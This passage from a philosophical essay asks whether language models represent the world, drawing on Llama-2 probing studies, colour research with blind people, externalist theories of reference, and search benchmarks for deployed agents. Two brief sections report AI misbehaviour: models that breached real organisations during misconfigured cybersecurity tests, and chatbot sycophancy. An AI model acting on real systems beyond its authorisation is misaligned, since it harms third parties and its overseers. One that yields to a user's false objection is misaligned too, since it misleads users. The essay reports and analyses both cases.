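### Places and dates in Llama-2

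Othello is a small, closed world with exact rules. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of real places and times in Llama-2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal numbers. They also trained probes to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books were released, and when newspaper headlines were published.

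They scored the probes on names left out of the training, using R², the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average position scores 0. On the largest model, with 70 billion adjustable settings, the probes scored 0.911 for places around the world, 0.835 for the deaths of historical figures, 0.885 for release dates and 0.746 for headlines. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

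A probe could score well even if the model recorded only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn each country's position from its own training and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving all the places in one country out of the probe's training and then using the probe to locate them. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location, so random guessing would give 0.5. With the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not at the right distance. They call this weak evidence that the model has some geography of its own, and they admit that the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions that do not follow national borders.

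A place name may also hint at its location. A place with "grad" in its name is more likely to be in eastern Europe than in Chile. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measures how well such clues predict location, using programs trained only on the short sequences of letters in each name. A probe's score is evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds the scores of these programs.

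| Places | Names in the dataset | R², smallest Llama-2 | R², largest Llama-2 | R², letters alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.33 |

The letters account for much, but not all, of the world score. In New York, where many names include a borough or a street number, they do about as well as the largest model. Garg's comparison suggests that the New York scores do not yet show any map, although Gurnee and Tegmark took the improvement from the smallest model to the largest as a sign that bigger models might eventually form detailed maps of cities.

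The same method helps to interpret the Othello results. Someone who knew which player had placed each disc, but ignored later changes of colour, would correctly identify 80 per cent of the squares. The linear probes for black and white did worse, so their results don't indicate whether the network tracks these changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for someone who ignored the changes.

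### Geography from the company words keep

The geography may come from simple facts about which words occur together, even if the letters of a name are not enough. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with an older technique that gives each word a single vector based on its neighbours in a large body of text. No network processes the sentence, so "Paris" has the same vector in every context. Linear probes on three sets of these vectors reached an R² of 0.48 to 0.61 for latitude, 0.55 to 0.66 for longitude, and 0.54 to 0.65 for the dates of historical figures.

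These vectors contain a very rough map. Even with the best of them, the median error was 2,879 kilometres, and predicted and true positions were almost uncorrelated within a single country. Llama-2 seems to contain a more detailed map, since probes on the largest model scored 0.864 within the United States. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is only approximate.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such maps in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months occur together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. They prove that, in models that learn vectors from word counts, this kind of pattern arranges the months in a circle. Similar patterns produce a line for historical years and a layout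 for cities. The circle remains even if one deletes every sentence that mentions two months, because each month also occurs with other seasonal words.

The statistics have this pattern because the months follow one another in a cycle and people write about them accordingly. Karkada and colleagues explain in detail how information about the calendar gets into a model. Their explanation is compatible with the view that the model's states carry information about the world, although critics of language models could take it as proof that the maps are only statistics. It does weaken the argument that only a sophisticated process could have produced an orderly map.

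Two other studies use Gurnee and Tegmark's data to examine the shape of the maps. Longitude is difficult for an ordinary linear probe because 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are close together on the globe but at opposite ends of the scale. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a closer fit, with a correlation of 0.931, when it treats longitude as a loop. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses a probe designed to find curves and surfaces, and finds them for release dates and American places in the smallest Llama-2. These studies describe the maps more accurately, but they do not show that the model uses them. Gurnee and Tegmark reported some simple interventions on individual parts of the network that respond to place or time, but nobody has shown control over a model's geography like that which Li and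 colleagues showed over Othello-GPT's board.

### Colours without sight

Colour is a harder case than geography because people usually learn about it by looking. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors for colour words in text-trained models with a standard three-dimensional colour space, in which colours that look alike are close together. They found a match between the two geometries, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. Li and colleagues cite this result as a forerunner of their own. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples that linked words such as "left" to positions in a grid written out as text, and then asked about words such as "right". They did the same with colours. The smaller models mostly failed, while the largest, a version of GPT-3, could often extend the pattern to words it had not been given.

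Both tests concern relations among colours, such as orange being closer to red than to blue. Text contains plenty of evidence about these relations, since people write about how colours compare, how paints mix and what sunsets look like. The tests don't show how much a model learns about perception more generally.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings that people had given in earlier surveys. Some ratings concerned qualities such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others concerned the senses, such as how strongly people experience a thing by smell or touch, or movement, such as how much they use their hands or feet with it. The models agreed with people most on ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory ratings, and least on ratings about movement. Models that had also trained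 on images came closer to people on the ratings related to vision, but the images may not be the whole reason, because commercial models tend to differ in many ways at once.

The pattern makes sense if people seldom write down what they do with their bodies. An instruction to pick up a cup does not usually mention which muscles to use. The pattern also fits an older result described in Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. A 2018 model could draw on both text and images to predict which words people would judge similar. It did best with concrete words when it relied mainly on images, and with abstract words when it relied mainly on text.

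Low agreement with people's ratings does not show that a model fails to understand the words. A person who cannot smell might give unusual ratings for "rose" and still use the word perfectly well. Ratings from people who lack a sense would therefore be a useful comparison, and there is good evidence about what blind people know.

### What people born blind know about appearance

John Locke thought that someone born blind could not understand colour. Research since the 1980s has cast doubt on this. Trott explains that blind people's judgements about which colours are similar often correlate well with those of sighted people, though they vary more from one person to the next.

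In 2021, the psychologists Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults for a common colour of various things, and then how likely it was that two of the same kind, picked at random, would be the same colour. Sighted people agreed with one another about the common colours more often than blind people did, but the two groups gave similar answers about how likely two things were to match. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs were more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. They also gave similar reasons, citing growth or evolution for natural things and people's purposes for manufactured ones.

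The blind participants' mistakes are revealing as well. Asked about polar bears, nearly all the sighted participants said that white fur hides the bears in the snow. Some blind participants said that the bears are black, because black absorbs heat in a cold place. The answer is wrong about the fur, but it is a sensible inference from true beliefs about colour and heat. (Polar bears do have black skin.)

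In an earlier study, published in 2019, Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny tested what 20 people born blind knew about the appearance of animals, and compared them with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on colour if they learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people rely heavily on inference. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal, for instance, can work out that it has fur.

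These studies show that people who have never seen anything can understand a good deal about what things look like. They count against the strong view that understanding "the car is red" requires being able to call up an experience of red. Seeing may still make a difference, since a blind person may know when two bananas will match in color and still not know what yellow looks like.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

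There is good evidence that people can learn about colour from what others say, but this may not extend to language models, because a blind person is missing one source of information and a model trained only on text is missing almost all of them. People born blind can feel the skin of a banana, smell that it is ripe and notice that dark clothes get hot in the sun. They also have bodies that move among the things they talk about. Trott thinks that language alone can provide some understanding, but warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable, and refers readers to Bender's longer criticism of the analogy.

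Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, is the most famous example of someone learning with few senses. Chalmers points out that she still had touch, smell, taste and the senses of her own body, and that she was not born deaf and blind. So her case does not show that someone could learn a language with no senses, and Chalmers knows of no human case that does.

A blind child also grows up among people who correct her. If she calls a lemon orange, her father can correct her while they are both holding it. This connects the correction to a particular object, and later she can ask about another one. Developers also correct models by rewarding some answers over others, but in text-only training the model and the judge never have the same object in front of them.

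Kim and Bedny hold that people build causal theories from what they hear, whereas programs that analyse text pick up only the patterns. That was a reasonable description of the word vectors of the time, but it is less obviously true of recent language models. Asking these models the question about bananas and trousers would not settle the matter, because they could have read the answers. A better test would ask about invented objects and look at the mistakes. If a model that did not know the colour of an unfamiliar animal made guesses like the one about polar bears, based on habitat and heat, that would be some evidence that it reasoned as the blind participants did.

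The emulated brain in the simulated town resembles a blind person more closely than a language model does, because it has a simulated body, several simulated senses and neighbours who can correct it. Without simulated eyes, it could presumably learn about virtual colours the way blind people learn about real ones.

### What a probe can detect

Decoding means using a probe to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. When it succeeds, it shows that the information is in those numbers, but sometimes it shows only that the information was in the text. Garg discusses probes that appeared to read a user's age, gender, education and income level from a chatbot's internal states with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A program that only counted words in the conversations did about as well, at 92 to 98 per cent, because the conversations had been written to reveal these things. In other cases,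 probes did much better than word counting. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones about the sizes of numbers were 97 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a program that counted words did no better than chance.

Intervention shows that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner describe how to investigate mistakes by combining probing with intervention. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are missing". If a probe indicates that the model has recorded the subject as plural, researchers can change that record to singular and see whether the verb becomes "is". If it does, the mistake probably came from the wrong record of the subject and not from a later error. Researchers must still assume what the state is supposed to record, because the experiment cannot establish that.

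Neither probing nor intervention can detect wide content. In the earlier notation, with T now covering a system's internal activity as well as its causal topology, content is C = g(T, E), but a probe's reading is only R = p(T). If two systems have the same T and different E, their contents may differ, but any probe, however good, must give the same reading for both. Intervention has the same limit, because after researchers change a network's states, its output depends on the changed states and not on where the words originally came from.

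Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probes on the coordinates of real places, but their results don't show that the model itself is connected to those places. If a twin Earth had the same cities in the same positions, and people there had written exactly the same text, a model trained there would have the same weights as Llama-2. Researchers there would also get an R² of 0.911 using the coordinates of their own cities, and if the two groups exchanged models, their results would not change. The probe is connected to our Paris because Gurnee and Tegmark chose our map. Whether the model has its own connection to our Paris is a separate question about where its training text came from.

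The Othello board raises the problem in a milder form. A game with the same rules and square names, but played with cups turned up or down instead of discs, would produce the same lists of moves. Othello-GPT's states could be said to be about discs, cups or the abstract pattern the games share. The abstract pattern seems the most natural choice, since the 20 million games were generated by computer, without any physical discs. If so, the network's states resemble thoughts about arithmetic more than thoughts about water, and success with Othello is limited evidence about words like "rain".

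The same holds for emulated brains. Recordings of the activity in Nora's copy and in the emulation that a fault produced by chance would match exactly, but on the teleosemantic view only Nora's copy is thinking about rain.

Internal measurements can still rule some things out. If a model had no state that differed between rain and snow, then no history could give it one state about rain and another about snow. A probe that finds no difference does not quite prove that there is none, because a better probe might find one, as happened when Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

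## Deployed models linked to data, tools and users

In the Llama-2 experiments, the model had only its training text and the prompt to work with. Many people now use such models inside larger systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a system consists of a language model and a harness, which is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back.

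### Five kinds of link

Externalists disagree about which connections give a word or an internal state its content, so whether a deployed system has the right ones depends on the theory. Such a system can have five kinds of link to the world, and the emulated brain that has always lived in the simulated town has a substitute for each.

Training text links a model to the things its writers dealt with. This link counts towards reference on Kripke's account of names and on Koch's adaptation of it to language models. The emulated brain, by contrast, learned its words from its neighbours, so the causal chains behind those words lead back to virtual rivers and people, unless the town library contains books from our world.

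Search results, files and sensor readings link the system to things as they are now. On Evans's theory, this link can affect what a name refers to, because a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Suppose a user asks about a councillor called Joan Hartley, and the only Joan Hartley in the training text was a novelist. After a search, most of the information in the conversation comes from the councillor. Teleosemantics also requires that training fitted the model's states to carry the new information, so attaching a camera is not enough. The emulated brain gets much more information about its own weather through its simulated eyes than a model gets about our weather from a rain gauge.

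Tools let the system affect things. If, as Papineau holds, the content of an alarm call depends partly on what its hearers do, the content of a command the system sends depends partly on what the receiving software does. The emulated brain also acts, but only on virtual umbrellas and doors.

A system is corrected when it receives the results of its actions. If it deletes a file and then tries to open it, it gets an error message. Van Duijn and colleagues count such messages as feedback from the world on the use of words like "file" and "delete", a kind of feedback that Bender and Koller's octopus never got. Files are a favourable example because the system can create and destroy them, whereas it can only measure rain or read about it. For teleosemantics, correction matters most when developers retrain the model on records of these episodes, since retraining strengthens the states that helped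 the system deal with files. It is less clear whether correction within a single session counts. Lalor, who thought that Swampman could acquire content almost at once, might accept that it does, but on Millikan's view it would not be enough. The emulated brain gets correction all day from its neighbours and from puddles, and its simulated synapses change as a result.

Users supply names and pointing words. If someone writes "my dog Rex won't eat", no training text has mentioned this dog. On Kripke's account, the model's "Rex" can still refer to the dog, because the owner named it and is now passing the name on. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that only the owner's "Rex" refers to the dog. Baggio and Murphy thought a model could not borrow the reference of words like "here". But "here" in a user's question refers to wherever the user is, and the model's answer can take its reference from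 the question.

So the emulated brain has links of all five kinds, but they end at different things.

### The same command on two networks

Suppose a model receives the text "restart server A" twice, once with its harness running in a closed test network and once with it running on a hospital's live network. The weights (the model's adjustable settings), the rest of the input and the software's random choices are the same both times, so every internal state matches and the model writes the same command. In the test network, the command restarts a machine that nobody depends on, while at the hospital it restarts the machine that handles appointments.

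In the earlier notation, only E has changed, so C can differ although a probe would give the same reading on both occasions.

The example resembles Twin Earth, but anyone with a spare network could carry it out, and the two occasions share a past. Oscar and his counterpart grew up among different liquids, whereas the same training produced the weights used in both networks. Only the present connection differs, so the reference of "server A" is more like wetness than sunburn. If an engineer moves the harness from one network to the other, the next command concerns the other machine, with no period of slow switching.

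It also makes "server A" more like "this apple" in Burge's example of Alfred than like "water". The model processes "server A" the same way whichever machine has that name. The example therefore shows that what a command is about can depend on the system's connections, but not that the system understands servers any better on one network than on the other.

The model's internal states in the two cases stop matching once results come back. The test machine might report after two seconds that it is running again, while the hospital's machine might take four minutes and three other programs might report errors. The model then receives different text in each case, so the differences between the machines lead to differences in its internal states.

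Confusing the two settings has practical consequences. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a report for Anadolu Agency. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that in most cases the models held a false belief about whether the environment was real.

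An externalist can easily explain how such a belief can be false. The belief is about whatever is at the other end of the connection, regardless of how it is described in the prompt. An internalist could reply that the model's state contains a description, such as "the machine that this connection reaches", which happens to fit a real machine. But the connection still determines which machine fits the description.

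### Answering questions with and without search

If links to the world improve understanding, one might expect a model to do better with them. The closest measurements compare the same model with and without web search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a preprint whose current version reports tests from August 2026, tested four models on 783 questions. Each question had a short answer settled before May 2024, so the models could have learned it in training. The models answered each question once without web search and once with it available. When it was available, they could choose whether to search, up to twice per question.

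Kale also wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who runs a certain company. The models answered these with their built-in search. In another comparison, a separate program searched Google for each question, and the model summarised the top two results before answering.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Changed facts, built-in search | Changed facts, separate program |
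|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

All four models gave more correct answers about older facts when they could search. Searching corrected 295 of Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong answers but made 33 of its right answers wrong. On questions about the changed facts, the models sometimes did not search, although they had no other source for the answers.

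The models also had to state their confidence. With search, they were right more often, but they overestimated how often they were right. The average gap between GPT-5's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 10 percentage points without search to 17 with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap grew from 8 points to 21.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with factual questions that users had asked chatbots. An automatic fact-checker broke each answer into claims, looked for evidence and gave a score between 0 and 1. With search, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 0.890 to 0.896, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved significantly, from 0.867 to 0.916.

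Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained almost 14 points in one and nothing in the other. Kale scored answers differently, requiring a match with a known answer, but the questions probably explain much of the contrast. A typical user query in the other study was "Foods high in protein", which any large collection of text answers many times, whereas Kale's questions require one name at one date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) focuses its search questions on rarely mentioned people and things, and on answers that require several facts, because models often do not store these well.

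Search seems to help most where the training text left gaps, as one would expect if it mainly supplies facts. Similarly, joining a library lets someone answer more questions, but she could already read. Kale's analysis of wrong answers fits this comparison, since the models usually went wrong by searching for the wrong thing or finding poor sources. Only 11 to 17 per cent of the sampled wrong answers about older facts came from misusing a relevant search result.

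*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested whether models could find and correct false statements in a text, a task closer to understanding. Search helped, but only slightly for strong models, and weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it. The paper concludes that search cannot fully replace a model's own grasp of the facts.

Another experiment kept the link the same and changed the model. *Search From the Start* (2026) compares two small language models, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained from the beginning to use search. On 500 questions, the ordinary model scored 5.8 per cent both with and without search, while the search-trained model scored 6.0 per cent without search and 21.8 per cent with it. Most of the improvement seems to have come from making better use of relevant evidence. A link to the facts can therefore fail to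 improve a model's answers if the model lacks the ability to use it.

These measurements are good evidence that search improves access to facts but weak evidence that it improves understanding, partly because Kale's questions were about single facts, such as names, rather than explanations. Search could also help a model understand why something happened by supplying the correct explanation, and access to a rain gauge could add to its referential competence. But neither would imply that the model has a better grasp of what rain is. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether using tools changes the internal representations that researchers have found in models.

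### Whether the model or the product has the links

The search engine, the stored notes and the directory that matches "server A" with a machine all lie outside the weights. A critic can therefore say that the product is connected to the world but the model is not. The last column of Kale's results gives this objection some support. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 66 per cent on changed facts with one search program and 88 per cent with another. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing what surrounds a model.

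However, something can have a relational property without containing everything the property depends on. When rain makes a coat wet, the cloud is not part of the wet thing. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms thanks to botanists who were not part of him, and a model's word could likewise refer to a machine thanks to a directory outside the model.

The critic is right that the weights alone cannot refer to Rex. Thousands of people may be using the same weights at the same moment, and several may have a pet called Rex. If one user's Rex is a spaniel and another's is a tortoise, the weights are no more closely related to one than to the other. A better candidate is the run, meaning the model's activity in one conversation. The same applies to "server A". A name like "Peano" is different, because its link to Peano comes from training and is the same in every run. So it may be a mistake to look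 for one system that has all five links.

Understanding might also belong to a larger system than the model alone. Andy Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can count as part of a person's mind if she consults it reliably. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the notebook to the records that a harness stores and retrieves. If the comparison holds, the model and its harness may understand things together, which would be a new version of the systems reply to Searle. Zhou and colleagues draw on the same idea but stop short of this conclusion. They treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as a design choice that affects how well the system works.

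The choice of boundary also affects whether understanding looks relational. Suppose understanding the weather requires the ability to find out whether it is raining. The model alone has this ability only because of its relation to a rain gauge, but if the system includes the gauge, the ability is internal to the system. The same problem arose with the coat and the water soaked into it. Two people could therefore agree about everything a deployed system does and still disagree about whether its understanding is relational, because they draw its boundary in different places.

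### Weights that stay fixed

A deployed model's weights normally do not change during use. Feedback reaches the model mostly as more text in its input, and affects the weights only if developers later train on records of the session. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) think this kind of fact counts against treating a language model as an autonomous agent. An organism is partly the product of its own activity, but they argue that a language model is not even directly affected by what it does.

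That seems true of the weights but not of a run, because each word the model writes and each error message it receives becomes part of its input for the next word. A man who can no longer form lasting memories can still ask for the cup in front of him and mean that cup. Referring to Rex during a conversation likewise does not seem to require any change that outlasts the conversation.

A model can find information in its input easier to use than information in its weights. After training on a sentence of the form "A is B", models often fail to infer that B is A. For example, a model may be able to name a celebrity's mother but not be able to name the celebrity when given the mother's name. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models have no such difficulty when the facts are in their input, so the problem lies in how training stores facts.

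The objection is stronger if teleosemantics is right. On that theory, what happens in a session cannot give the model's states new functions unless something selects them, which normally happens only in retraining. If a run makes a mistake about a file, the states that later acquire content from the mistake therefore belong to an updated model. The run itself ends with the conversation, whereas a person's mistakes can shape her own later thoughts.

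### Answering for what one says

A lawyer called Lee filed a brief that cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a case that a language model had made up. The blogger anotherpanacea uses the episode in *Denotation Without Answerability* to argue that a model's sentences can refer to things, and be true or false, without the model being answerable for them. Lee was answerable because lawyers have a duty to read the cases they cite and a court can punish them if they do not, but no court can disbar a language model.

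But being liable to punishment has little to do with understanding. A four-year-old who says that the dog is asleep is not legally responsible for the claim, but she understands it. A more relevant kind of answerability is giving up a claim that turns out to be false, as Burge's patient did when he accepted that he did not have arthritis in his thigh.

Anotherpanacea draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars to describe this second kind. Sellars thought that a language needs both good inferences between sentences and observation that keeps those sentences in line with the objects they are about. A model on its own can produce text in the form of a legal citation without anything requiring that the case exist. If the system first searches a database of cases, it can find that *Matter of Bourguignon* is missing and drop the citation before anyone reads it. Anotherpanacea concludes that a model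 can take part in a practice that the world corrects, but is not such a practice by itself.

Corrections from users are less reliable, because a user may be wrong. Ceron and colleagues found sycophancy in about 9 per cent of answers, and their definition includes accepting a dubious premise without criticism. If a system withdraws a citation because the database does not contain the case, its answer depends on the case, but if it would have withdrawn a genuine citation just as readily because the user objected, its answer depends on the user's opinion. The apology may look the same either way, so telling them apart requires testing whether the system keeps true claims when a user objects.

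### Having something to lose

A deployed system might refer to things and respond to correction but still be only an instrument, like a thermometer. Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, argues that current language models are instruments in this sense because nothing is at stake for them. A bacterium eats sugar and may die if it mistakes poison for it. When a model makes a false statement, at most its weights change during training. Ishita doesn't require that a system be alive, only that its errors have consequences for the system itself.

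A teleosemanticist would object to the words "at most". If content comes from selection, then an adjustment of the weights that makes errors less likely is the sort of consequence that gives states their content. Ishita's condition may also be easier to meet than it appears, because it counts consequences for achieving goals as well as for survival. A system that restarts the wrong server fails at its task. Barandiaran and Almendros would answer that the goal came from somebody else, since a language model does not set its own goals or standards. This is a real difference from a bacterium, whose need for food does not depend on anyone's instructions.

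It is less clear that the difference concerns understanding. Nobody thinks that a bacterium understands sugar, so having something to lose is not enough. People also understand plenty about matters in which they have no stake, such as the Andromeda galaxy. Ishita could reply that people build such ideas out of others that they acquired through bodily life, in which mistakes did matter. That may well be how human beings learn, but a claim about how we learn does not establish what every possible thinker must need. (Chalmers's pure thinker would be a counterexample if such a being is possible.)

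If stakes matter, the emulated brain may have a stronger claim to understanding than the language model. In a sufficiently detailed simulated town, its body can go hungry, and it may die if it mistakes a toadstool for a mushroom. The language model can restart a real hospital server, but if it restarts the wrong one, the patients are harmed rather than the model.
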